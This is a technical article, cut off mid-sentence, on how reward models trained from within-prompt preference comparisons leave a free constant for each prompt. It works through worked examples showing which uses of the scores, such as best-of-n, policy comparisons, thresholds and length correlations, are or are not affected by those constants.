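# Which uses of language-model reward scores survive a separate constant added for each prompt

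## Why comparison data leave a free constant for each prompt

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and returns another, called the response. A reward model is a separate model that reads both and gives the response a numerical score meant to track how good it is. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several responses, to train language models, and to filter training data. Most reward models learn from comparisons in which an annotator marks the better of two responses to the same prompt. These comparisons provide information about the difference between the two responses' scores, but not about how scores for different prompts should compare. A separate constant can therefore be added to all the scores for each prompt without changing how well they fit the comparisons. These constants affect some uses of the scores but not others.

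### From comparisons to scores

A preference dataset is a long list of triples: a prompt $x$, the response the annotator chose, $y_c$, and the response the annotator rejected, $y_l$. Turning the list into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, list sports, psychometrics and social choice among its other applications. Each competitor $i$ has a positive strength $\gamma_i$ and beats competitor $j$ with probability $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$. Taking logarithms of the strengths gives scores that can be any real number, and for responses to a prompt the rule becomes

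$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73 percent chance, and one that scores 2 higher has an 88 percent chance.

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes the standard construction. Developers take a pretrained language model and attach a small linear layer, the head, to its final hidden state (the vector of numbers in which the network encodes the text it has processed), so that the network outputs one number. They then adjust the weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over the dataset of

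$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

A pair contributes 0.31 to the Bradley-Terry loss when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower.

For example, an original reward model and a shifted model might each score three responses to prompt A and three to prompt B. The shifted model is a copy of the original with 4 added to every score for prompt B.

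| Response | Original model | Shifted model |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| a2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| a3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| b1 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| b2 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| b3 | −1.0 | 3.0 |

Under the original model, b1 beats b2 with probability $\sigma(1.8-0.5)=\sigma(1.3)$, about 0.79. Under the shifted model, the probability is $\sigma(5.8-4.5)$, which is also $\sigma(1.3)$. The probabilities that b1 beats b3 (0.94) and that b2 beats b3 (0.82) are also the same under both models, and the scores for A's responses have not changed. The two models therefore have the same loss, whatever the annotators chose. Yet the original model ranks a1 first among the six responses, while the shifted model ranks b3, the worst answer to B, above a1.

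### Exactly one constant per prompt

The general argument is one line long. Let $f$ be any function of the prompt, and let $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + f(x) - r(x,y_2) - f(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The loss depends on the scores only through such differences, so $r$ and $r'$ have the same loss on every possible dataset of within-prompt comparisons. The per-prompt offset $f(x)$ can be any function of the prompt, such as its length or an entry in a table of random numbers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that it could even depend on what the responses to a prompt have in common, as long as it is the same for all of them. $r$ and $r'$ also have the same pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual test of a reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory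 of deep learning, accordingly calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

That leaves open whether the comparisons might fail to fix something else besides. They don't, at least in principle. Suppose two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ give the same preference probability for every pair of responses to every prompt. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so two equal probabilities can only come from two equal differences:

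$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Move the terms for each response to its own side:

$$r'(x,y_1) - r(x,y_1) = r'(x,y_2) - r(x,y_2).$$

The left side depends only on $y_1$ and the right side only on $y_2$, and the equation holds for every pair, so $r' - r$ is the same for all responses to $x$. Calling this difference $f(x)$ gives $r' = r + f$.

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data and a correct model would fix its value. Within-prompt differences are identified. If annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p$, the score difference is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The unit of the scale is also identified, since doubling every score would change the probabilities. Offsets are not identified. A million annotators comparing every pair within A and every pair within B would recover the gaps of 1.0 and 1.0 for A and of 1.3 and 1.5 for B, but their comparisons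 would not determine the 4. The six numbers in the example therefore reduce to four gaps that the data determine and two offsets, one for each prompt, that remain free.

Richer feedback within a prompt doesn't determine the constant either. Annotators sometimes rank several responses at once, and the standard model for rankings, Plackett-Luce, assigns the top place with probability $e^{r(x,y_i)}/\sum_j e^{r(x,y_j)}$. An offset multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{f(x)}$, which cancels. The lower places work the same way. The constant also stays free in models that don't use the logistic curve. Fang and colleagues describe a broad family of comparison models, including ones with ties and ones in which the judge reports by how much one item wins, and all of them depend on the scores only through differences.

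### The comparison graph

Comparison data can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for every prompt-response pair and a line between any two dots that annotators have compared. Each line supplies one difference in score. The gap between two responses that nobody compared directly is the sum of the differences along a path between them, so if a1 leads a2 by 1.0 and a2 leads a3 by 1.0, then a1 leads a3 by 2.0. If no path exists, the data don't determine the gap. In ordinary preference data every line joins two responses to the same prompt, so the dots for A and the dots for B form separate components of the graph, and adding a constant to every score in one component leaves all the measured differences unchanged.

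Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, treat the general case for the Bradley-Terry model. They write that "no amount of data" can settle the ranking of two items from different groups if there are no comparisons between the groups. Their algebra also shows how many constants are free. The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the likelihood curves as the scores move, and the likelihood stays flat in any direction with eigenvalue zero. There is one such direction for each connected component of the comparison graph, and it raises every score in that component equally. For the six responses of the example, the flat directions are $(1,1,1,0,0,0)$, which raises all of A, and $(0,0,0,1,1,1)$, which raises all of B. The shifted model differs from the original by 4 times the second vector.

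In 1957, Ford worked out when the Bradley-Terry likelihood has a unique best-fitting set of scores. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) restates his condition as requiring that, however one divides the objects into two non-empty groups, some object in each group has beaten some object in the other at least once. One convention, such as requiring the scores to sum to zero, then fixes the remaining constant.

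Ford's condition can fail in two ways. If one group has played the other and never won, the likelihood keeps improving as the gap between their scores grows, so no finite best fit exists. More data would usually fix this. If the groups have never met, as with prompts A and B, every gap between them fits equally well, and more data of the same kind does not help. Wu and colleagues advise analysing such groups separately, which for reward models would mean treating each prompt as a separate tournament with its own zero point.

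For a reward model, a dataset with 50,000 prompts has at least 50,000 free constants. Textbooks tend to mention only one. Lambert, for instance, notes that adding the same $c$ to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, which is true but understates the freedom. The habit presumably comes from the Bradley-Terry model's older applications, where the graph is connected. It is also connected in chatbot arenas, where people compare answers from two language models and the scores belong to the language models themselves. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites an arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. Only one constant remains there because the comparisons link every pair of models, directly or through other models.

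In reward modelling, by contrast, Sun and colleagues note that annotators typically compare each response only once, which gives $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses. If every response is treated as a separate item, the comparison graph consists of unconnected pairs, each with a winner that never lost. A prompt with four responses compared in two separate pairs would have two unconnected groups, each with its own free constant. One constant per prompt is therefore the best case, and it requires comparisons that connect all the responses within each prompt. Reward models can still be trained on such sparse comparisons because they don't estimate a separate score for each response. They fit one function to the text of all the responses, so a pattern learned from one pair carries over to others.

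Sun and colleagues also prove that a neural network fitted in this way approaches the true reward "up to an additive constant", meaning one constant shared by all prompts. Their bound applies to the difference in reward between two compared responses, which their set-up allows to come from different prompts. If the dataset contains no such pairs, the bound covers only differences within a prompt, and each prompt again has its own free constant. Subtracting the average score over the whole dataset, a common normalisation, removes only one degree of freedom, so the constants can still vary between prompts.

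### What would join the prompts

Comparing responses to different prompts would fix the prompts' constants relative to one another. Suppose annotators compared a1, as an answer to A, with b1, as an answer to B. The original model predicts that a1 wins 55 percent of the time ($\sigma(2.0-1.8)$), and the shifted model predicts 2 percent ($\sigma(2.0-5.8)$). A few dozen judgements would be enough to tell the two models apart. Because the score differences within each prompt are already known, measuring this one pair well also fixes the scores of all three B responses relative to all three A responses. Connecting $N$ prompts takes at least $N-1$ such pairs.

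Sun and colleagues argue for collecting such cross-prompt comparisons. They observe that the theory does not restrict comparisons to one prompt, and that responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt, so a noisy annotator mislabels fewer pairs. They tested this on two Anthropic datasets of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with responses from six language models and 40,000 labelled pairs. They trained some reward models on same-prompt pairs and others on pairs drawn at random across the dataset. Each reward model then chose one of 500 responses to each test prompt, and the models trained on cross-prompt pairs chose better responses. The advantage was large when the two responses to a training prompt were similar in quality and shrank when they differed widely.

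This is weaker evidence about offsets than it looks. Picking the best of 500 responses to one prompt requires only a correct order within that prompt, so the models' offsets could not have changed the result. The researchers also took their labels from an existing reward model instead of people. A reward model returns a number for any text, so it can rank a sonnet against a proof. But if that model had itself learned from same-prompt pairs, its cross-prompt labels would reflect its own unidentified offsets. The test also doesn't show whether people can make such comparisons consistently. They would need a common standard for judging answers to different questions, and they may well not share one.

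Absolute ratings are the other route. Here an annotator grades a single response, say on a scale from 0 to 4, and the reward model learns to predict the grade by minimising the squared error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show how this differs from the Bradley-Terry loss. For the responses to one prompt, the average squared error splits into two parts,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - h_j)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2,$$

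where $h_j$ is the rating of response $j$, $e_j = r_j - h_j$ is the error, and bars denote averages over the prompt's responses. An offset leaves the within-prompt part alone and changes the part that compares the averages. If the original model's average for B matched the average rating, the shifted model's error on B would be larger by $4^2 = 16$. So ratings do fix an offset, namely the one built into the raters' own use of the scale, with whatever leniency or severity they bring to particular kinds of prompt.

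The free constants therefore come from the training signal, and some released reward models do not have them. Of the six models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski study most closely, three were trained on pairwise preferences and three on ratings of single responses. Some larger models, such as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, were trained on both.

### A trained network outputs some offset anyway

A trained network returns a definite score for every response, so it has a definite offset for every prompt. The comparisons alone did not determine that offset, so something else in the training process did. The offset is therefore not necessarily noise.

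The simplest reward model is a table with one adjustable entry per response. For each pair, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss raises the chosen entry and lowers the rejected one by the same amount, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of a prompt's entries. If the table starts at zero and is trained on plentiful comparisons from the example, A's entries end at 1.0, 0.0 and −1.0, and B's end at about 1.37, 0.07 and −1.43. Both prompts still average zero because initialisation alone determines the offset in such a model.

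Actual reward models share their parameters across prompts. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, describe each prompt as having a Bradley-Terry model of its own, with a single network standing in for all of them at once. The score is $W^\top h(x,y)$, where $h(x,y)$ is the final hidden state and $W$ is the head, which starts out as a vector of random numbers. Suppose for simplicity that only $W$ changes in training. One gradient step on a pair from prompt A adds a small multiple of $h(A,y_c) - h(A,y_l)$ to $W$. The score of a response $y$ to prompt B then moves in proportion to

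$$\big(h(A,y_c) - h(A,y_l)\big)^\top h(B,y).$$

There is no reason for this to average to zero over the responses to B. A comparison between two answers to A thus shifts the offset of B, although no line in the comparison graph connects them. (Full training also changes the hidden states, which makes the formula messier and leaves the coupling in place.)

A prompt's offset depends on which features the network has learned to reward. If the features that separate good answers from bad ones within prompt A are also more common in the answers to prompt B, then B's scores rise as a group, and this could be quite informative when B's answers really are better. If the network has learned to reward length or tone instead, B's offset will reflect length or tone. The loss does not distinguish between these cases as long as the score differences within each prompt fit the comparison data.

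Developers can also narrow the choice of offsets deliberately. Hong and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the scores in each training batch towards a sum of zero, to limit extreme scores and make the reward model generalise better. This penalty favours some offsets over others only by convention, and provides no evidence about whether the answers to B are better than the answers to A. Such evidence can still affect the offsets through the shared parameters. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the offsets of several released models do carry useful information about quality, although the Bradley-Terry loss does not guarantee this.

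## How to test whether a use of scores depends on the offset

A use of reward scores is any procedure that starts from a table of scores and ends in a result, such as a chosen response, an average or a trained policy (a language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt). Write $U(r)$ for the result that the scores $r$ produce. The use is offset-invariant if

$$U(r+f) = U(r)$$

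for every table of scores $r$ and every function $f$ of the prompt. This definition suggests a cheap check, which is to add a random constant to each prompt's scores, run the procedure again and compare the results. If the result changes, the use depends on the offsets, because one counterexample is enough. If it stays the same, a different set of constants might still have changed it, so a proof is better.

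### The general test

Pick one response to each prompt as a reference, call it $y_0(x)$, and subtract its score from the others:

$$d(x,y) = r(x,y) - r(x,y_0(x)).$$

A use of scores is offset-invariant exactly when its result can be computed from $d$ alone. If the result can be computed from $d$, offsets don't change it, because they don't change $d$. Conversely, suppose that a use $U$ is offset-invariant. The quantity $-r(x,y_0(x))$ depends only on the prompt, so it is a permissible offset, and adding it to $r$ gives $d$. Invariance then means that $U(r) = U(d)$, so applying $U$ to $d$ gives the same result as applying it to $r$.

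If a3 and b3 are the references in the earlier example, the original and shifted models give the same table, with 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0 for A and 2.8, 1.5 and 0.0 for B. The table therefore doesn't determine whether a1 scored higher than b3, which is true under the original model and false under the shifted one.

*On the Limits of Topological Data Analysis for Statistical Inference* (2020) credits Eaton (1989) with the theorem behind this test, that a function is invariant if and only if it is a function of a maximal invariant. A maximal invariant is a summary that stays the same under every permitted change and differs between any two datasets unless a permitted change turns one into the other. *Uniform minimum risk equivariant estimates for moment condition models* (2019) gives the differences from one fixed element as the maximal invariant for a list of numbers under a common shift. Each prompt's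 reward scores have their own shift, so a use of the scores is independent of the offsets if and only if it can be computed from one such list of differences for each prompt.

The choice of reference does not affect whether a use passes, but it can affect the result if the subtraction becomes part of the use. Suppose a developer subtracts the reference scores and then keeps the top three of the six responses. This procedure is offset-invariant, but it keeps b1, a1 and b2 if the reference is the worst response to each prompt, and a1, b1 and a2 if the reference is the best. To remove the offsets, the developer has assumed that a3 is as good as b3 in the first case, or that a1 is as good as b1 in the second, and the comparison data support neither assumption.

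### The zero-sum rule

Many uses are weighted sums of scores,

$$S(r) = \sum_x \sum_y a(x,y)\, r(x,y),$$

with weights $a(x,y)$ that don't depend on the scores. For these, the test reduces to addition. An offset changes the sum by

$$S(r+f) - S(r) = \sum_x f(x) \sum_y a(x,y).$$

A weighted sum of scores is offset-invariant exactly when its weights add to zero within every prompt. If they do, adding any offset $f$ leaves the sum unchanged. If the weights for some prompt add to a nonzero total, an offset of 1 for that prompt alone changes the sum by that total.

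In statistics, a contrast is a set of weights that add to zero. *Contrast Specific Propensity Scores* (2020) gives the example $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1)$, which compares the average of two groups with a third. For a weighted sum of scores not to depend on the offset, its weights must form a contrast within each prompt. The difference between the scores of a1 and b1 has weights 1 and −1, which add to zero overall but to 1 within A and −1 within B, so it changes from 0.2 under the original model to −3.8 under the shifted one.

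An overall sum of zero is enough only where the data connect all the items. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) proves this, in a simple additive model, for leaderboards where shared scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent) link the language models. Ordinary preference data have no such links between prompts.

Now consider a policy's mean score. If prompt $x$ comes up with probability $p(x)$ and policy $\pi$ gives response $y$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, the mean is

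$$J(\pi) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

The mean score of one policy fails the test because its weights within a prompt add to $p(x)$, which is positive. The difference between two policies' mean scores on the same prompts passes, because its weights are $p(x)\big(\pi_1(y\mid x) - \pi_2(y\mid x)\big)$, which add to $p(x) - p(x) = 0$ within each prompt.

For example, if prompts A and B are equally likely, a policy that always gives the best response has a mean score of 1.90 under the original model and 3.90 under the shifted model. A policy that picks among the three responses at random has means of 0.72 and 2.72. The difference between the policies is 1.18 under both models. If the policies had answered different mixes of prompts, the weights within each prompt would no longer sum to zero, and the offsets could change the difference.

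The rule needs care when the scores themselves determine the weights. Best-of-n samples $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, which gives that response a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. An offset doesn't change which response wins, but it does change the winning score, because the weights sum to 1. The winner's lead over the runner-up stays the same because it weights their scores by 1 and −1, which sum to zero.

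### Four strengths of invariance

An offset can change part of a use's result and leave the rest the same. The classification of uses therefore needs four labels, each for a different part that stays the same.

- The number itself: the best-response policy leads the random policy by 1.18 under both models.
- Only the ranking or choice: b1 is the best answer to B under both models, although its score is 1.8 under one and 5.8 under the other.
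- Only the expected value over samples: if an evaluator draws separate random prompts for two policies from the same source, the offsets cancel on average but not in any single draw.
- Only the optimum: if a developer passes scores through the logistic function before averaging them, the best policy stays the same, but other policies can change places.

Normalised training signals can meet the strictest standard. *VeriGate* (2026) trains language models on rewards for the separate steps of a response. It takes all the rewards in a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The results stay exactly the same if a constant is added to all the group's rewards or if they are all multiplied by a positive number. Dividing by the standard deviation goes beyond what offset-invariance requires, and it removes information about how far apart the responses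 to one prompt are compared with the responses to another, which comparisons do identify.

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales each reward model's scores so that the lowest in the whole dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then records which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher. In the example, adding 4 to B's scores stretches the overall range, so the rescaled gap between a1 and a2 falls from 0.33 to 0.17, but a1 is still preferred. An average of the rescaled gaps over prompts would therefore depend on the offsets, while a count of preferences would not.

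When the offset leaves only the expected value unchanged, an estimate from a finite sample can be badly wrong. Suppose an evaluator draws one prompt for each policy, and the best-response policy gets prompt A while the random policy gets prompt B. The best-response policy then leads by 1.57 points on average under the original model but trails by 2.43 under the shifted model. Using more prompts reduces this error, and using the same prompts for both policies removes it.

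Because the logistic function is nonlinear, adding a constant for each prompt can change the ranking of policies without changing which policy is best. Suppose policy P answers with a1 and b2, and policy Q answers with a2 and b1. After the logistic transformation, P averages 0.75 and Q averages 0.79 under the original model. Under the shifted model, P averages 0.93 and Q averages 0.86, so their order reverses. A policy that answers with a1 and b1 is best under both models.

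Without such a curve, the distinction disappears. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) studies the effect of adding an extra reward $F$ to an arbitrary reward function in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps. It proves that $F$ preserves the best policies for every original reward function exactly when it preserves the whole ordering of policies, and that both hold exactly when every policy is equally good under $F$ alone. A per-prompt offset meets this last condition if the prompts are fixed, since every policy then receives the same average offset.

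### Matching the data to the use

The test so far takes for granted that offsets are what the data leave open. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a framework that works for any kind of data. They treat a data source as a function $D$ that takes the true reward function and returns what a learner would observe with unlimited data. Two reward functions with the same $D$ are indistinguishable to the learner. The source therefore sorts all reward functions into groups, and the learner could end up with any member of the true reward function's group. A use $U$ also sorts reward functions into groups, according to the result they produce. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if

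$$D(r_1) = D(r_2) \implies U(r_1) = U(r_2).$$

A use of scores tolerates the ambiguity in the data if all reward functions that the data cannot distinguish lead to the same result. Bradley-Terry comparisons within prompts cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt, but they can distinguish all others, so tolerance is equivalent to offset-invariance.

Skalse and colleagues also show that anything computed from an ambiguous object inherits its ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds that if an intermediate object contains too little information for a use, so does everything derived from it. Therefore, without new data or an extra assumption, no processing of within-prompt comparisons can recover the quality of answers to prompt A relative to answers to prompt B.

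Offsets appear in this literature as potential shaping. A designer picks a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state $s$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel in sequence, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out that the policy does not affect the starting state, so shaping does not change the ordering of policies. If the prompt is the starting state and the response is the episode, then shaping adds the offset $f(x) = -\Phi(x)$ to the total reward.

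One of the framework's theorems could be misleading if applied directly to reward models. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of complete episodes determine the reward except for shaping with the same potential at every starting state, which amounts to adding a single constant to all scores. But their comparisons include episodes with different starting states, which is like comparing a1 with b1, and ordinary preference data contain no such pairs.

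Under the Bradley-Terry model, the size of the gap between two responses' scores can be inferred from how often annotators prefer the worse one. If annotators never made mistakes, their choices would show only the order of the responses, which is enough for best-of-n but not for comparing mean scores. In the example, policy Q beats policy P by 0.15 on average under the original model. Raising a1 from 2.0 to 3.0 keeps the order within every prompt but puts P ahead by 0.35. The zero-sum rule therefore guarantees a usable number only if the comparison model correctly describes how score gaps affect annotators' choices.

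How much the full ordering of policies determines was a question that Skalse and colleagues left for later work. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates the answer from a paper by Skalse and Abate. Two reward functions order all policies in the same way exactly when they differ by potential shaping, by multiplication by a positive number, and by a change to how rewards depend on random next states that keeps their averages the same. For single responses that receive one score each, the last change has no effect. What remains is

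$$r'(x,y) = c\,r(x,y) + f(x), \qquad c > 0,$$

with the same $c$ for all prompts. Offsets are thus harmless for ranking policies, while a different scale for each prompt is not.

Richer data shrink the groups. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model in which the quality of each response follows a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. Preferences leave a shift of $r$ free, along with a common scaling of $r$ and $s$. The method adds two yes-or-no labels, which record whether a response is better than a lower standard $\tau_1$ and a higher standard $\tau_2$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the normal quantiles of the two yes-rates. Then $z_k = (r-\tau_k)/s$, and two equations determine the two unknowns:

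$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

With these labels, every use of the scores is valid, including comparing a1 with b1, if annotators apply the two standards in the same way to every prompt.

Assumptions about the form of the reward can have a similar effect. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) shows that a model whose items share parameters can remain identifiable even when the comparison graph is disconnected. If quality were a fixed multiple of length, comparisons within A would determine the multiple, and the multiple would determine every score for B up to one constant common to both prompts. A reward model also has shared parameters, but a large network can represent a great many offsets. Nobody knows that the true reward has the form the network tends to learn, so it is safer to allow every $f$.

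### A classification of uses

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list six operations on scores and how an offset affects each. The first six rows of the table below give these operations with the labels defined above, and the remaining rows add other uses. "Nothing" means that the comparisons guarantee no part of the result.

| Use of the scores | What stays the same | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two responses to one prompt | The number itself | The weights are 1 and −1 |
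| Best-of-n | The choice | All candidates move together |
| Difference between two policies' means on the same prompts | The number itself | The weights cancel within each prompt |
| Ranking policies by mean score on the same prompts | The ranking | Every mean moves by the same amount |
| Keeping the top share of responses across prompts | Nothing | Whole prompts move up or down the list |
| Accepting responses above one threshold | Nothing | Whole prompts move across the threshold |
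| Mean score of one policy | Nothing | The weights add to the prompt's probability |
| Difference between two policies on separate random prompts from one source | The expected value | The average offset is the same for both |
| Difference between two policies on different kinds of prompts | Nothing | The average offsets differ |
| Training update that weights each sampled response by its raw score | The expected value | Response probabilities add to 1, so their gradients add to 0 |
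| Training signal normalised within each prompt | The number itself | Subtracting the mean removes the offset |
| Policy with the best mean score after a penalty for leaving a reference policy | The optimum, and the ranking | Every policy's total moves by the same amount |
| Mean of scores after a logistic transformation | The optimum | The curve compresses some gaps more than others |
| Keeping the top share after subtracting a reference score | The choice, for a given reference | The reference replaces the offset |
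| Variance within prompts | The number itself | It depends only on differences |
| Total variance | Nothing | It includes differences between prompts |
| Correlation with length within prompts | The number itself | It depends only on differences |
| Correlation with length over all responses | Nothing | Offsets may rise or fall with length |
| Calling a response good because its score is high | Nothing | The zero point is arbitrary |

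*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that applications such as safety gating, which fall under the row on thresholds, need an extra calibration layer to convert scores into probabilities. A layer that applies the same rising curve to all prompts can make the probabilities right on average, but it cannot change the order of any two responses, so b3 would still receive a higher probability than a1 under the shifted model.

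### Statistics that look alike

Statistics with nearly the same name can fall on opposite sides of the test. The variance of the scores for one prompt is

$$\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)^2,$$

which contains only within-prompt differences. The total variance has the same form, but its sum also runs over pairs such as a1 and b1. In the example, the average variance within prompts is 0.99 under both models. The total variance is 1.07 under the original model and 3.93 under the shifted one.

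The share of total score variance that lies between prompts rises from 8 percent under the original model to 75 percent under the shifted one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that a suitable offset can give this share any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1. They also note that a strictly increasing transformation of all the scores can change the share without changing which responses a pooled selection keeps. A high share by itself is therefore poor evidence about whether such a selection is good or bad.

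Correlations with length are more likely to mislead developers, who compute them to find out whether a reward model favours long answers. Suppose a1, a2 and a3 have 300, 250 and 200 words, and b1, b2 and b3 have 150, 100 and 50. Within each prompt, the correlation between score and length is almost exactly 1 under both models. Over all six responses, it is 0.69 under the original model and −0.52 under the shifted model. A developer who looked only at the pooled figure could conclude that the shifted model favours short answers, even though it scores the longer answer higher in every comparison it was trained to make. Subtracting each prompt's mean from both the scores and the lengths before pooling would give the same strongly positive correlation for both models.

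### Invariance and accuracy

An offset-invariant result can still be wrong. If a reward model reversed every preference, best-of-n would choose a3 and b3 under any offsets, and the difference between two policies would always have the wrong sign. Invariance rules out errors from the free constants but not errors in the within-prompt differences, which can be large. In one set of experiments by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, small reward models ordered 73 to 76 percent of held-out within-prompt pairs correctly. A single annotator had rated each response, so some of the misordered pairs presumably reflect noise in the ratings, but none of them can be due to offsets.

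A use of scores that fails the test can still give a correct result. If the answers to B really were much better than the answers to A, the shifted model would be the better one and its ranking of b3 above a1 would be correct. A developer would need evidence other than within-prompt comparisons to know this.

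## Choosing among responses to the same prompt

Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses to a prompt, compares only scores that share an offset. It therefore selects the same response under the original and shifted reward models, and the probability of each outcome is unchanged. If the language model produces b1, b2 and b3 equally often, best-of-2 returns them with probabilities 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 under either reward model. Reranking, which orders all the candidates instead of keeping one, is invariant for the same reason.

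Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked this numerically by subtracting one constant per prompt from the scores of responses to 378 prompts. They did this eighteen times, and the order of responses to each prompt never changed. However, adding a large constant can turn two close scores into a tie because of rounding. For example, in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

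### Building preference pairs

Developers also use reward scores to make new preference data. They sample several responses to a prompt, then label the highest scorer as chosen and the lowest as rejected. Both models in the example produce the pairs (a1, a3) and (b1, b3).

A developer may want to drop pairs whose scores are close, since the reward model is more likely to have ordered those pairs wrongly. The gaps are 1.0, 1.0 and 2.0 for prompt A and 1.3, 1.5 and 2.8 for prompt B, so a minimum gap of 1.2 keeps one pair from A and all three from B, whichever model supplies the scores. Ranking all six pairs by gap and keeping those with the widest gaps compares pairs across prompts, but it is also unaffected by the per-prompt constants.

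The minimum gap does depend on the unit of the scores. If every score were half as large, only the pair (b1, b3) would pass. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1.2 means annotators prefer the higher-scoring response 77 percent of the time. A model trained on ratings from 0 to 4 uses a different unit, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) notes that reward models differ in scale by orders of magnitude. A developer who switches reward models would therefore have to reset the minimum.

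Adding a constant for each prompt can change which pairs pass a fixed score threshold. Suppose the developer wants rejected responses that are mediocre but not terrible, and keeps a pair only if the rejected response scores at least −0.5. The developer drops the pair from B under the original model, which gives b3 a score of −1.0, but keeps it under the shifted model, which gives b3 a score of 3.0.

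### When to stop sampling

Ordinary best-of-n draws the same number of responses for every prompt, which is wasteful when a good one appears early. Adaptive versions stop once the best response so far is good enough. Whether a per-prompt offset matters depends on how the developer defines "good enough".

Suppose the system stops at the first response that scores at least 1.9, and each response is equally likely on every draw. For A, only a1 passes under either model, so the system needs three draws on average. For B, no response passes under the original model, because the best, b1, scores 1.8, so the system keeps drawing until it reaches the developer's limit. Under the shifted model, every response to B passes, and the system returns b3 as often as b1. With a fixed threshold, the offset can therefore change both which response the user receives and how many draws the system makes.

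The alternative is to stop when the expected gain from another draw is less than a fixed penalty per draw, say 0.4 points of reward. If the best response so far is a2, another draw has a one in three chance of producing a1 and gaining 1.0. The expected gain is 0.33, so the system stops. If the best so far is b2, another draw has a one in three chance of gaining 1.3. The expected gain is 0.43, so the system continues. The shifted model leads to the same decisions because it gives the same gains.

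Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, connect this rule to Pandora's box, a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. A searcher pays to open boxes with random prizes and may keep the best prize found. When all the boxes have the same known distribution, the best policy is to stop once the best prize reaches a value $\tau$ that satisfies

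$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, r - \tau)\big] = c,$$

where $r$ is the next prize and $c$ is the cost of opening a box. An offset raises every score by $f(x)$ and therefore raises $\tau$ by $f(x)$ too. With a cost of 0.4, $\tau$ is 0.9 for A under both models, while for B it is 0.6 under the original model and 4.6 under the shifted one. The expected-gain rule is thus also a bar, but one that moves with the prompt's scores.

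Kalayci and colleagues reject a fixed bar because the median score varied widely over 100 prompts, even with 960 responses to each. They instead convert a score $v$ into an acceptance rate,

$$\min\{1,\; 2\,\sigma(v - \kappa)\},$$

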